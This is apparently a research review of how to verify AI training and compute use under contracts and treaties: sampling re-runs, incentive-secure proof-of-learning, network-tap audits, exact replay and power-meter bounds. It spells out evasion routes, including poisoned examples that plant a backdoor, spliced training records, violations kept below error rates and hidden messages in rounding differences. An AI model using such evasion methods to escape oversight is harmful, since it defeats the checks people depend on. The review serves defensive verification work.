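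A prover can more easily confine a violation to a few segments when the rule is about data. For example, an agreement might forbid training on code that exploits security flaws. The verifier could find such code by searching the data in the transcript, so the prover would list harmless data in its place. Only the segments that used the forbidden data would then fail a re-run. If there are ten such segments out of 10,000, the verifier has to re-run about 2,600, a quarter of the training run, for a 95% chance of re-running at least one of them. If there is only one, it has to re-run 9,500 for the same chance.

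Some violations can be confined to a few training steps. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,401 poisoned examples planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In their setup, these examples would spread over at least 22 groups of four steps, but large training runs use much bigger batches, so the same examples might fit into a step or two. By contrast, a provider that skips a quarter of the training steps leaves traces throughout the record, and checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time. Changing a tenth of a model's parameters at a single step can affect just one block, and the customer then has to check half of the blocks for an even chance of finding it.

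Shavit's definition counts a transcript as false only if its data or settings differ from the real ones by more than a set amount, so a procedure could fully meet the standard and still let through a handful of forbidden examples.

Spot checks are more likely to catch cheating when the segments are smaller. Suppose forbidden data affects 100 consecutive steps of the 100,000-step run. With segments of 100 steps, it affects one segment in 1,000, and re-running 1% of the training catches it 1% of the time. With segments of ten steps, it affects ten in 10,000, and the same amount of re-running catches it nearly 10% of the time. Smaller segments also require more record-keeping. For a model with eight billion parameters, AFTUNE slowed training by 18% with the largest blocks Jin and colleagues tried and by 36% with the smallest.

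The verifier can also check some parts of the run more often than others. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on verifying privacy-preserving training, gives a formula for the chance of missing a violation. If the verifier re-runs step t with probability p_t, the chance of a miss is the product of (1 − p_t) over all the affected steps. For example, a run might have 1,000 segments, of which the verifier can check ten on average. If the last 100 segments are the most useful to a cheater, the verifier could check each of them with probability 5% and each of the others with probability about 0.6%. It would then have a 40% chance of detecting a violation in ten of the last 100 segments, compared with 10% under uniform checking, and about a 5% chance of detecting one in ten of the others. The verifier has to know which segments are most useful to a cheater, but not how useful they are.

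Some violations affect so few segments that re-running a practical number at random is unlikely to catch them. For example, a prover might join the records of two different runs, so that only the point where they meet is false. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, random re-running would probably miss that point, and a better defence is to run tests that take little compute on every segment. The verifier can look for sudden jumps in the weights or use the overfitting test from Choi and colleagues. It can also compare hashes to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended.

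### Re-running in proposals for treaties

Two reports on verifying AI treaties include re-running among their main tools, but neither description of the method specifies what fraction to sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes re-running "small segments" with much less compute than the original run, and rates the method as moderately feasible after one to five years of development. The main obstacle is building a data centre that both sides trust with their most sensitive secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines re-running randomly sampled parts of the work with further tests meant to rule out forged records, though its authors are unsure which tests would be enough.

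In both reports, re-running is one step in compute accounting. The prover declares what its chips did, the verifier confirms a sample of the declared work, and the two sides add up the chip time to see whether enough is unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. This suggests estimating the violating share from the chip time a forbidden run would need. A run of 10^26 FLOPs would take up about 2.3% of a month's capacity at a developer the size of OpenAI. If the developer hid that run by declaring work it had not done, about 100 checks on equal portions of its declared chip time would have a 90% chance of hitting a false one, which is about the same number as for chip inspections. Five checks would have a chance of just over 10%, enough to deter a developer that stood to lose nine times what it could gain.

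Re-running a segment shows whether the declared work gives the declared result, but not how much chip time it took. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOPs may use 1.5 × 10^25, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. A prover could claim to have repeated calculations when it had not and use the spare third of its chip time for something else, and every segment of the declared run would still pass. To catch this, the verifier also has to estimate how long the declared work should have taken, for example from the chips' speed and power use.

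The declared program can be deceptive too. It might load finished weights hidden in the data instead of training, and a re-run would reproduce the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking that the code has the structure of real training, but lists detecting such code and data as an open research problem. One suggestion is to store the programs securely and examine them again when better tests exist. A prover planning a long violation would then have to worry about future tests as well as current ones.

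## Checking paid training jobs with a fixed reward and penalty

Zishuo Zhao and colleagues calculate the number of checks from what a cheating prover stands to gain and lose, which neither Shavit nor Jin and colleagues put a figure on. Both figures are easy to find when somebody pays the prover to train a model. A prover that cheats saves computing costs but risks losing its pay and any deposit it has put down. The scheme, called incentive-secure Proof-of-Learning, was first posted in 2024 and has since been revised. It was designed for blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain in return for a reward. Bitcoin rewards computers for solving useless puzzles, and Zhao and colleagues propose rewarding them for training models instead.

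A job has T stages of equal length and costs M to train honestly. The prover publishes a hash of the weights after each stage, and the verifier then picks α stages at random and re-runs them. The protocol fixes the random seed that sets the order of the data, so an honest stage should match exactly. If all α stages match, the prover receives the reward R. If any fails, the prover receives nothing and forfeits a deposit of γR, where γ is the penalty ratio. Zhao and colleagues want γ as close to zero as possible because large deposits discourage people from taking part. They assume that faking a stage costs nothing, that the prover cares only about money, and that an honest job makes a profit.

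### One prover and one job

Suppose a job has 1,000 stages, costs $1,000 to train and pays $2,000, with no deposit. A prover that fakes one stage saves $1. If the verifier re-runs one random stage, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the fake stage, in which case the prover loses the $2,000 payment. Faking the stage therefore loses the prover $2 on average, which is more than the $1 it saves.

In general, faking one stage saves M/T and risks losing (1 + γ)R with probability α/T. Honesty pays when

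α(1 + γ)R > M

The number of stages cancels out, and R is larger than M for any job worth taking, so one check is enough, even without a deposit.

Faking more stages doesn't help the prover. A prover that fakes a share x of the job gains G = xM if it isn't caught and loses L = (1 + γ)R − xM if it is. The deterrence threshold, G/(G + L), is then xM/((1 + γ)R), which is always below x, the chance that a single check hits a fake. Faking fewer stages doesn't help either, because the gain shrinks in the same proportion as the chance of being caught.

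### When provers race

In the scheme as Zhao and colleagues designed it, several provers may work on the same job, and only the first to finish earns anything. Skipping stages then saves money and also gets a prover to the finish sooner. Suppose that skipping 1% of the work raises the chance of winning by up to λ percent of its value. Faking one stage can then bring in an extra λR/T on average, and deterring it requires

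α(1 + γ)R > M + λR

If λ is 10, the $2,000 job needs 11 checks without a deposit, or six with a deposit equal to the reward.

The main theorem covers every amount of faking. Let P(ρ) be the chance of winning for a prover that honestly trains a share ρ of the stages, with P(0) = 1, and let β = M/R. The theorem assumes that

- the job has at least two stages;
- P is differentiable, and P′(ρ)/P(ρ) always lies between −λ and 0;
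- re-running a faked stage exposes it with at least a constant probability κ.

With no penalty at all, honest training then makes a profit and beats any cheating if

R > M ∫₀¹ P(ρ) dρ / [P(1) − (1 − κ)^α]

α ≥ max{2(λ + β)/(βκ), 2 ln(T/β)/κ}

The integral is the share of the training cost that an honest prover expects to pay, since the prover stops work when a rival finishes. The first condition therefore requires a reward slightly above what would make honest work profitable. The second condition sets the number of checks, which grows only with the logarithm of T.

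A second theorem adds a penalty. The reward then only has to make honest work profitable, and the number of checks no longer depends on T:

α > max{β/(γκ), λ/κ}

Without competition, P is always 1 and λ is 0. The table shows how many checks the theorems then require if the reward is twice the training cost.

| Penalty | Stages | Checks if re-running always exposes a fake | Checks if it does so half the time |
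|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 16 | 31 |
| None | 1,000,000 | 30 | 59 |
| 10% of the reward | any number | 6 | 11 |
| Equal to the reward | any number | 1 | 2 |

The theorems give enough checks to deter cheating, but not the smallest number possible, so the first row has 16 checks where one would do. The logarithm comes from a proof step that ensures a prover faking most of the job makes no profit, although deterrence only requires that it make less than an honest prover.

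### Why would the verifier bother to check?

This section has so far assumed that the verifier is honest. But re-running stages costs money, and if the checks deter everyone from cheating, a verifier that approves every job without checking will always be right. Once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. This problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, already arises on the Ethereum blockchain. According to *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), computers on Ethereum can earn more by skipping the verification of other people's work and doing their own work instead.

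A bonus for catching cheats doesn't solve the problem. If re-running a stage costs $1 and catching a cheat brings an extra $500, a verifier loses money on average by checking whenever fewer than one job in 500 is fraudulent. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) points out that no fixed bonus is large enough to make checking profitable once cheating is rare enough. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) finds that in a simple version of the game, the only stable outcome is that provers sometimes cheat and verifiers sometimes check.

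Zhao and colleagues address this by giving verifiers something to find even in honest work. The prover trains a random share of the stages with one of two alternative seeds, which doesn't harm the model, and commits in advance to which stages these "flags" are. A verifier earns a bonus for each flag it identifies correctly and pays a fine of twice the bonus for each wrong report, so a verifier that approves everything without checking loses money. The scheme uses two kinds of flag because, with only one, a verifier could report every mismatch as a flag without re-running the stage to confirm it.

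The flags weaken the checks. A cheating prover can claim that a faked stage is a flag, and a verifier that expects honest work will guess which kind of flag it is, with an even chance of matching the prover's claim. That lowers κ from 1 to 1/2. Five verifiers re-run the same stages and vote, but κ falls to 5/16 if one of them colludes with the prover and to 1/8 if two do. The verifiers would have to check 60% more stages than without collusion in the first case, and four times as many in the second.

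### Tests and overheads

Zhao and colleagues tried the scheme on two small image-recognition networks, each trained for 1,000 stages. A fifth of the stages were flagged, the reward was twice the training cost, and there was no penalty. Without competition, honest training paid best even when each verifier checked only one stage. When each checked ten or more, a prover lost money unless it had trained at least 90% of the stages honestly.

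With 50 stages checked, each verifier spent 6.1% of the time that training had taken. All five together used about 31%, which is a lot for a method meant to avoid repeating the work. Each verifier also had to download 14% to 18% as much data as the training had generated.

These tests ran on a single graphics card, so rounding differences between chips did not arise. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for such differences in a similar scheme for fine-tuning. It compares gradients (the directions in which training would next move the weights) and sets limits based on advance measurements of how far honest runs on different chips drift apart. Its checks caught every attack tried on the stages that were re-run, but occasionally rejected honest work, up to 1.1% of the time when the limits came from a different dataset.

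False alarms change the payoffs, because an honest prover may lose its deposit too. If the checks catch a cheat with probability d and flag an honest prover with probability η, only the difference d − η deters. Su and colleagues also add V, any private benefit that the prover gets from an undetected cheat, such as a backdoor in the customer's model. Honesty then pays when

(d − η)(1 + γ)R > saved cost + (1 − d)V

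The paper calculates the tradeoff between checks and penalties for one small fine-tuning job. Re-running 1% of the job adds about 3% to the computing and requires a deposit of about $2,436. Re-running 10% adds 28% but lowers the deposit to $256.

### Removing the race

In *SEDULity*, Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) object to making provers race because only the winner's training is useful. They also argue that if everyone is honest, the prover with the most computing power always wins, which gives the others a reason to cheat. Their other objection is that a prover could pass off a rival's model as its own, but the revised version of Zhao and colleagues' scheme prevents this by making the random seed depend on the prover's identity.

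SEDULity gives each prover its own job at random and takes a deposit from everyone beforehand. It also compares profit per hour instead of profit per job. This matters because faking a whole job takes almost no time, so a prover could submit one fake after another and collect whenever one got through. Cao and colleagues therefore require that a completely faked job lose money on average. When honest work is profitable and the verifier checks at least two stages, it is enough that

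γ ≥ (1 − κ)^α / (1 − (1 − κ)^α)

If re-running always exposes a fake, no penalty is needed. With flags, κ is 1/2 and the condition becomes γ ≥ 1/(2^α − 1). The penalty must then be at least a third of the reward with two checks, about 3% with five, and 0.1% with ten.

There is less evidence for SEDULity than for the scheme it builds on. Cao and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 participants without training any models. At the best setting, 86.8% of the simulated computing went into new training, and the rest went into checking and repeated work.

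Both schemes treat each job separately, which can be misleading when a provider does many jobs on one deposit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) examines this problem for companies that are paid to answer queries with one AI model but might secretly use a cheaper one. Suppose a provider saves $10 each time it cheats, has a deposit of $5,000, and loses a fifth of the remaining deposit each time it is caught. If the verifier checks 1% of the answers, the expected penalty is $10, just enough to deter cheating. After the first detection, the deposit falls to $4,000 and the expected penalty to $8, so the provider gains by continuing to cheat. Shang and colleagues calculate that a persistent cheat could earn between 1.5% and 8% more than an honest provider in three existing systems, even though the expected penalty in each is enough to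 deter cheating in a single round. Confiscating the whole deposit at the first detection removes this advantage.

### Why governments are different

By cheating, a paid prover can save at most the cost of the job, which anyone who rents chips can estimate. But a government that secretly trains a forbidden model spends extra on computing, and its gain is whatever the model is worth to it, which corresponds to V in Su and colleagues' formula.

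That gain can be large even when the violation is small. Suppose the verifier re-runs ten of the 1,000 stages in the earlier $2,000 job. If the prover fakes one stage to save $1, it has a 1% chance of losing $2,000, so no deposit is needed. But if tampering with that stage is worth $1 million to the prover, the deposit has to be about $99 million.

Zhao and colleagues recognise that some trainers may have outside reasons to corrupt a model, so their gain from cheating is unknown. For these trainers they use a confidence target instead, as Shavit did. A trainer that fakes more than (2T/α) ln(1/ε) stages passes one verifier's checks with probability at most ε. With 1,000 stages and 50 checks, for instance, a trainer that fakes 120 or more stages has at most a 5% chance of passing.

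The penalty doesn't carry over to AI treaties either. In a paid job, the prover hands over a deposit before starting, and failing a check is enough to lose it. No government has put down a deposit against breaking an AI treaty. A government caught cheating could dispute the inspectors' findings, and its loss would depend on what other governments were willing to do.

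## Recording all workloads and auditing a random few

A treaty between governments might limit how they use AI models as well as how they train them, so the verifier may need to know about everything a data centre did, not just one declared job. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in June 2026, describes a system in which devices on the network record all traffic in and out of the data centre and the verifier later audits a few randomly chosen records.

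Cankaya designed the system for rival governments, such as the US and China, each acting together with all its companies. They might agree to register every model, run only approved models (even internally), and ban uses such as fraud. Cankaya thinks totals, such as the FLOPs used in training, reveal too little to enforce such rules, and so wants a record that identifies each piece of work. The equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and governments should be able to add it to existing data centres within weeks or months.

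### From network tap to verdict

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, usually without disrupting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed putting taps on every wire that carries information between an AI cluster and the outside world. In the working draft, an audit then goes as follows:

1. A request reaches the chips, and the model's answer leaves. The tap hashes both, along with all the other traffic, and sends the hashes to the prover and the verifier.
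2. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking secrets. It keeps the traffic, with a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover loads the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre.
4. The facility holds at least three small clusters with no outside connection. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster compares the data with the hashes, re-runs the work and screens it for forbidden uses.
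5. If the clusters agree, the facility releases a short result in a format that both sides chose beforehand.

Cankaya thinks the facility needs several clusters because there is little hope of building a complex chip that two rival governments would both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build shared electronics and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

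The system is better suited to monitoring the use of models than their training. To monitor a training run, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or cover the much faster links between its chips, where they could probably record only random samples. In a reply to a reader, Cankaya suggested starting with the use of models and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. The records would still make secret training harder, because the prover would have to invent other work to account for the chips' time, and that work should fail a re-run.

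The draft treats the prover as a covert adversary, who stops cheating when "detection likelihood × cost of getting caught exceeds expected gain", or dL > G. This condition assumes that a cheater keeps its gain after detection, which is right here because the verifier examines records after the work is done. Cankaya adds that the penalty has to come in time to matter, but gives no figures for L or G and asks readers how much secret computing would be enough to defeat a treaty.

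### What a clean audit rules out

Without G and L, the draft's appendix uses a confidence target. It asks how large the violating share q could be if all n checks come back clean. Setting the chance of that, (1 − q)^n, to 5% gives the largest share that the verifier cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

So 300 clean checks put the violating share below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%, whatever the size of the fleet.

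To illustrate how much computing the checks might take, the appendix uses zero-knowledge proofs. These would let the prover show that a computation gave a particular result without revealing its inputs, and could eventually replace the sealed facility. With zkLLM, a system that produces such proofs for language models, one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya applies this rate to a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. For a model 100 times as large, the appendix assumes each proof takes ten times as long, extrapolating from how zkLLM's proving time grew with model size.

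| Proofs a day | Violating share ruled out (95% confidence) | GPUs needed, 13-billion-parameter model | GPUs needed, model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.7% | 1 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 0.28% | 10 | 100 |
| 11,000 | 0.028% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 108,000 | 0.0028% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Even the 10,000 GPUs in the last row are only 5% of the fleet. With 11,000 proofs a day, the verifier would check about one in 1.6 million of the smaller model's requests.

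The table gives the resources sampling would require, but nobody can install this system yet. zkLLM calculates with whole numbers, while AI chips use decimals and round them at every step, so its results differ slightly from theirs. Reproducing the chips' rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem.

### From shares to training runs

A small share of a large fleet can still do a lot of computing. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs, each running at 10^15 FLOPs per second (about the speed of an H100), can perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOPs in a year. One percent of that is about 6 × 10^25, three times the compute used to train GPT-4. A tenth of a percent is 6 × 10^24, more than twice the compute used for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run. A verifier that made 3,000 checks in a year and found nothing wrong could not rule out a secret run of 6 × 10^24 FLOPs.

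The number of checks needed therefore depends on the fleet's size, as it does for chip inspections. If a fleet performs C FLOPs over some period and the secret run uses H of them, about 3C/H checks give a 95% chance of detecting the run. For this fleet over a year, that is about 190 checks for a run of 10^26 FLOPs, 900 for one the size of GPT-4's, and 61,000 for one the size of GPT-3's.

Even 61,000 checks a year is about 170 a day, which two GPUs could handle at zkLLM's speed for the 13-billion-parameter model. Deterrence could require far fewer checks. If the loss were nine times the gain, Cankaya's condition would require a detection probability of just over 11%, and eight checks a year would be enough to deter a run of 10^26 FLOPs.

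However, auditing a given share of the records may not cover the same share of the computing, because records vary in size. A request for a one-line answer and a request to analyse a whole library might each count as one record, although the second takes thousands of times as much work. If the verifier draws records with equal probability, a prover could hide a large run behind a few very large false records. The verifier should therefore draw each record with probability proportional to the computing it reports, as the 3C/H rule assumes.

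### When an honest record fails

The calculations so far also assume that an honest record never fails a check. In practice, a re-run might differ from the record because the prover lied, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. But if the prover can plausibly blame a mismatch on a fault, cheating becomes safer.

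Several readers pressed this point in replies to the draft. One doubted that the verifier could rely on inspector agents, the AI programs that would screen the re-run work for forbidden uses. This reader thought the agents would raise so many false alarms that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore them.

Another reader objected that an exact re-run fails if any part of the software behaves unpredictably, and that requiring predictable software everywhere would slow down honest work and drive it to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that running a model usually gives identical results under the same conditions, and that anyone can test this by repeating a run. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them, and returned to the problem of false alarms, arguing that a cheater could keep its violations rare enough to pass for ordinary errors and wait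 for the verifier to get used to dismissing them.

Cankaya proposes addressing this attribution problem by testing the system beforehand, so that both sides know which faults are common and what causes them. The two sides would also agree on a procedure in which the prover discloses more and more information until the cause is clear. The draft does not specify what that procedure would involve, partly because that is a political question. The reader thought this missed the difficulty, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any procedure can establish.

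Rerunning the work on three clusters can reveal a mistake by one of them, because its result will differ from the other two. But it can't distinguish a fault on the prover's chips during the original run from a lie by the prover. In both cases, the three new results will match each other but not the record.

False alarms also raise the deterrence threshold, as in Su and colleagues' scheme for paid training jobs. Let f be the probability that an audit flags a compliant party, and suppose that a flag costs that party L, just as it would a cheater. Complying then has an average payoff of −fL instead of zero. If detection wipes out the gain, cheating is deterred when

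(d − f)L > (1 − d)G

If the cheater keeps its gain, the right-hand side is simply G.

### How many flags to require

If the verifier makes 1,000 checks and an honest record fails only 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one honest record fails is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, so most compliant parties would face an accusation.

The verifier could instead raise the alarm only after several failed checks. The table shows the effect if every false record fails its check and errors are independent. The last column assumes that detection eliminates the gain from cheating.

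| Failed checks needed | Chance of flagging a compliant party | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share | Loss needed to deter a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% | 86% | 0.6 × G |
| 3 | 8% | 99.9% | 32% | 2.8 × G |
| 5 | 0.4% | 98.5% | 5% | 19.4 × G |

Requiring five failures almost eliminates false accusations and still catches nearly every prover with a violating share of 1%, but it misses a 0.1% share about 95% of the time. On the fleet of 200,000 GPUs, a 0.1% share is the secret run of 6 × 10^24 FLOPs.

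Making more checks helps only if the verifier knows how often honest records fail. If it makes 10,000 checks and requires 20 failures, it still flags only about 0.3% of compliant parties, and its chance of catching a 0.1% violating share rises from 5% to 53%. But a compliant party whose honest records actually fail 0.2% of the time will produce about 20 failures in 10,000 checks, and so will a cheater with a 0.1% violating share whose honest records fail 0.1% of the time. No number of checks can tell the two apart by counting failures, so a cheater can escape detection by keeping its violating share within the verifier's uncertainty about the error rate.

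Errors may also come in groups. One wrongly logged software version could make hundreds of honest records fail at once, which would invalidate any threshold set on the assumption that errors are independent.

The verifier could treat the first failure as a reason to draw more records from the same chips and dates, rather than set a fixed threshold for failures. A secret training run would leave more false records there, while a random error probably wouldn't recur. This would fit the escalating procedure that Cankaya wants.

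The draft does call for an agreed limit on faults, but for a different reason. A malicious verifier could cause faults to get secrets out of the sealed facility, one bit at a time. The draft sets no figure for this limit either.

### Replaying a record exactly

The best remedy would be a check that honest records almost never fail. The main obstacle is that chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together).

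Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that the order is usually predictable. The prover has to record

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how it divided the work among the chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the extra record-keeping is about one number per step.

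When these conditions stayed the same, repeated runs on ordinary software gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different chips of the same model. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, so a verifier wouldn't need the prover's hardware. In a test on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values compared in one part of the calculation.

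There were exceptions. Some programs for models with heavily compressed weights combine parallel results in the order they finish, which varies from run to run. Of the models Cankaya tested as released, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave varying results for this reason. On H100s, the imitation also did not match a proprietary Nvidia routine used for some very short inputs. The imitation does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word and include most frontier models, but repeated runs of several such models on real chips did match each other.

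Exact replay also catches some cheating that an approximate comparison misses. If a prover secretly processes extra requests alongside the declared ones, the larger batch can change the rounding. When Cankaya re-ran A100 work on an H100 without imitating the A100's rounding, the effect of a wrong batch size could not be distinguished from the ordinary differences between the two chips. Exact replay can still miss a wrong batch size, because some batch sizes give identical results, especially when the model reads inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

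The paper estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters would keep about three server processors busy, or at least thirty if the extra computation needed to imitate the rounding is included. These checks would have a 96% chance of catching a false record if 0.1% of records were false. But the 3,200 requests come in 50 batches of 64, and the 96% figure depends on false records being scattered among the batches. If the cheater falsifies whole batches, the verifier has in effect made only 50 checks, and its chance of catching the cheating falls to about 5%. Picking single requests from many different batches would work better, although the verifier may then have to re-run the rest of each batch too.

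Exact replay remains unproven for training. The experiments covered only the use of finished models, and computing weight updates can involve more operations whose order varies. Programs that fix the order exist, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses them because they make training more stable. If a prover does not use them, the verifier has to allow some tolerance when comparing results. Nguyen and colleagues used such a tolerance and wrongly rejected 3% of honest runs.

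It also takes a lot of testing to show that errors are rare. The 3/n rule applies to honest records too, so the verifier needs 3,000 honest replays without a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the verifier makes 1,000 checks and acts on the first failure, the error rate must be about one in 100,000 for it to flag only 1% of compliant parties. Establishing that rate takes 300,000 honest replays without a failure. In one of Cankaya's tests, seven models of chip gave identical results in ten runs each. The predictable arithmetic is good reason to expect few rounding errors, but such tests reveal little about rare hardware faults or mistakes in the prover's logs.

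### When the check needs a tolerance

If exact replay is impossible, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduced this difference for language models by having the verifier use the same random seed as the prover. A model normally picks each word partly by chance, but with the same seed an honest re-run should pick nearly all the same words. Rounding still causes a few differences, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a prover could hide messages in them.

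A verifier can compensate for weak checks by making more of them, but only if false alarms are extremely rare. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing companies that run language models for customers, gives an example in which a company cheats on 10% of requests and a check has only a 1% chance of exposing a bad answer. About 3,000 checks still give a 95% chance of catching the company. The example assumes no false alarms. If honest answers failed just 0.1% of the time, a compliant company would have about three failures in 3,000 checks and a cheating company would have about six, so the two would be hard to tell apart.

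Repeating a check does not fix a badly chosen tolerance. Alimoğlu (2026) tested this in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, using a small system in which a language model answered quiz questions. The verifier re-ran each question up to five times and measured how much the recorded answer differed in meaning from the new ones. It accepted the recorded answer if the median difference was below a fixed tolerance.

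The limit accepted every honest answer, but also most confident falsehoods. It rejected 3 of 29 invented answers with one re-run and 2 with five. One accepted answer had the order and dates of two Civil War battles reversed. The limit had to be loose enough for questions where honest answers vary a lot, which made it far too loose for the rest. More re-runs didn't help because they only measured the distance more precisely, and it was already within the limit.

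Alimoğlu then set a separate limit for each question, based on how much the five re-runs differed from one another. This caught 19 of the 29 invented answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best single limit that rejected no honest answers caught nine. Against an attacker who knew the new rule, the separate limits caught 11 of 15 false answers. But with three re-runs instead of five, they rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers.

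"Sample size" in Alimoğlu's title refers to re-runs of one record. Checking more records still helps, because even a test that catches only 2 in 29 false records will eventually catch one. The experiment was small and did not involve training. Its fifteen honest answers all passed, but that is consistent with a test that rejects honest answers as often as 18% of the time, far above the 0.1% that is already a problem over 1,000 checks. The useful lesson for training checks is to fit the tolerance to each segment, so that one noisy part of a run does not loosen the test for the whole run.

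### Work that leaves no record

Re-running recorded workloads cannot show that the chips did nothing else, so Cankaya also wants the verifier to look for spare capacity. One way to measure the chips' activity is to put a power meter on their supply, where the prover's software cannot alter the readings.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. If the declared work might have used a lot of energy or a little, the difference leaves room for other work. Their bound on the hidden work, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format, is the smaller of

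h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + E/(r_cov C_max)   and   (1 − h)γ

Here h is the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_cov is the lowest energy per hidden operation. E is the uncertainty about the energy the machine uses for everything except calculation, and C_max is the number of operations the machine could perform. The first expression is how much hidden work the energy readings allow. The second is how much fits into the remaining time, where γ accounts for hidden work in a faster number format.

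For an A100, the bound peaks at 1.16, when the declared work takes up 42% of the machine. The meter could then miss more operations than the whole machine could perform in the declared format. This worst case may not be achievable. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without using more total energy than an honest run.

The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work, measures its energy use, and knows the clock speed of the prover's chips. No method can yet reliably reveal the clock speed, and without it, re-running barely helps. Assuming that the hidden work resembles the ordinary language-model calculations that were measured lowers the bound to 0.071, and a better estimate of the chip's other energy use lowers it to 0.059.

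Even a fraction of 0.059 would leave room for a lot of undeclared work. The measurements cover only single A100s, but if the same fraction held for the fleet of 200,000 GPUs, a year's hidden work could reach 3.7 × 10^26 FLOPs, about three-quarters of the compute used to train Grok 4. Sampling 3,000 records limits falsely declared work to about a sixtieth of that. A verifier relying on both methods would therefore gain little from checking more records until it could better rule out undeclared work.

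Cankaya's main safeguard against undeclared work is to control what leaves the data centre. A secretly trained model is of little use if its weights cannot get out and nobody can send it requests. The taps cover the network, and shielding, filters and jammers would limit hidden signals over radio or power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping these signals below a few thousand bits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, a 535-billion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers would take about 270 years to leak. Short answers from a model running secretly inside would get out much faster, so the taps are less effective at preventing secret use of a model than theft of its weights.

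None of this covers data centres that the verifier does not know about. A reader objected that the system needs a reliable way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as outside the draft's scope, and expected the solution to be more political than technical.

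## A treaty model that calculates how much monitoring deters

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates what a government would gain or lose by cheating, which Cankaya did not quantify. The calculation is based on what two rival countries would each get by pausing AI development or by racing. Gan then works out how much monitoring would keep either country from cheating and whether both would agree to pay for it.

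In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop making their most advanced AI more capable while continuing safety research. In the main example, the pause is meant to last 36 months. A country violates the agreement through a "breakout", in which it secretly keeps making its AI more capable. Either country could do this, so each is both prover and verifier.

### Four outcomes and their payoffs

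Each of the two countries can pause or advance, so each faces four possible payoffs. In the example, a country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control over the future at another 4. If both pause or both advance, they share control equally. A catastrophe destroys all of this value. Its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

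| Payoff | This country | The other country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (cooperation) | pauses | pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T (breakout) | advances | pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R (race) | advances | advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S (waiting) | pauses | advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Without monitoring, both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

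### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme if there were one. The response window, w, is the number of months in which a finding still comes early enough to help. If findings come at random moments, the probability of at least one within the window is

d = 1 − e^(−mw)

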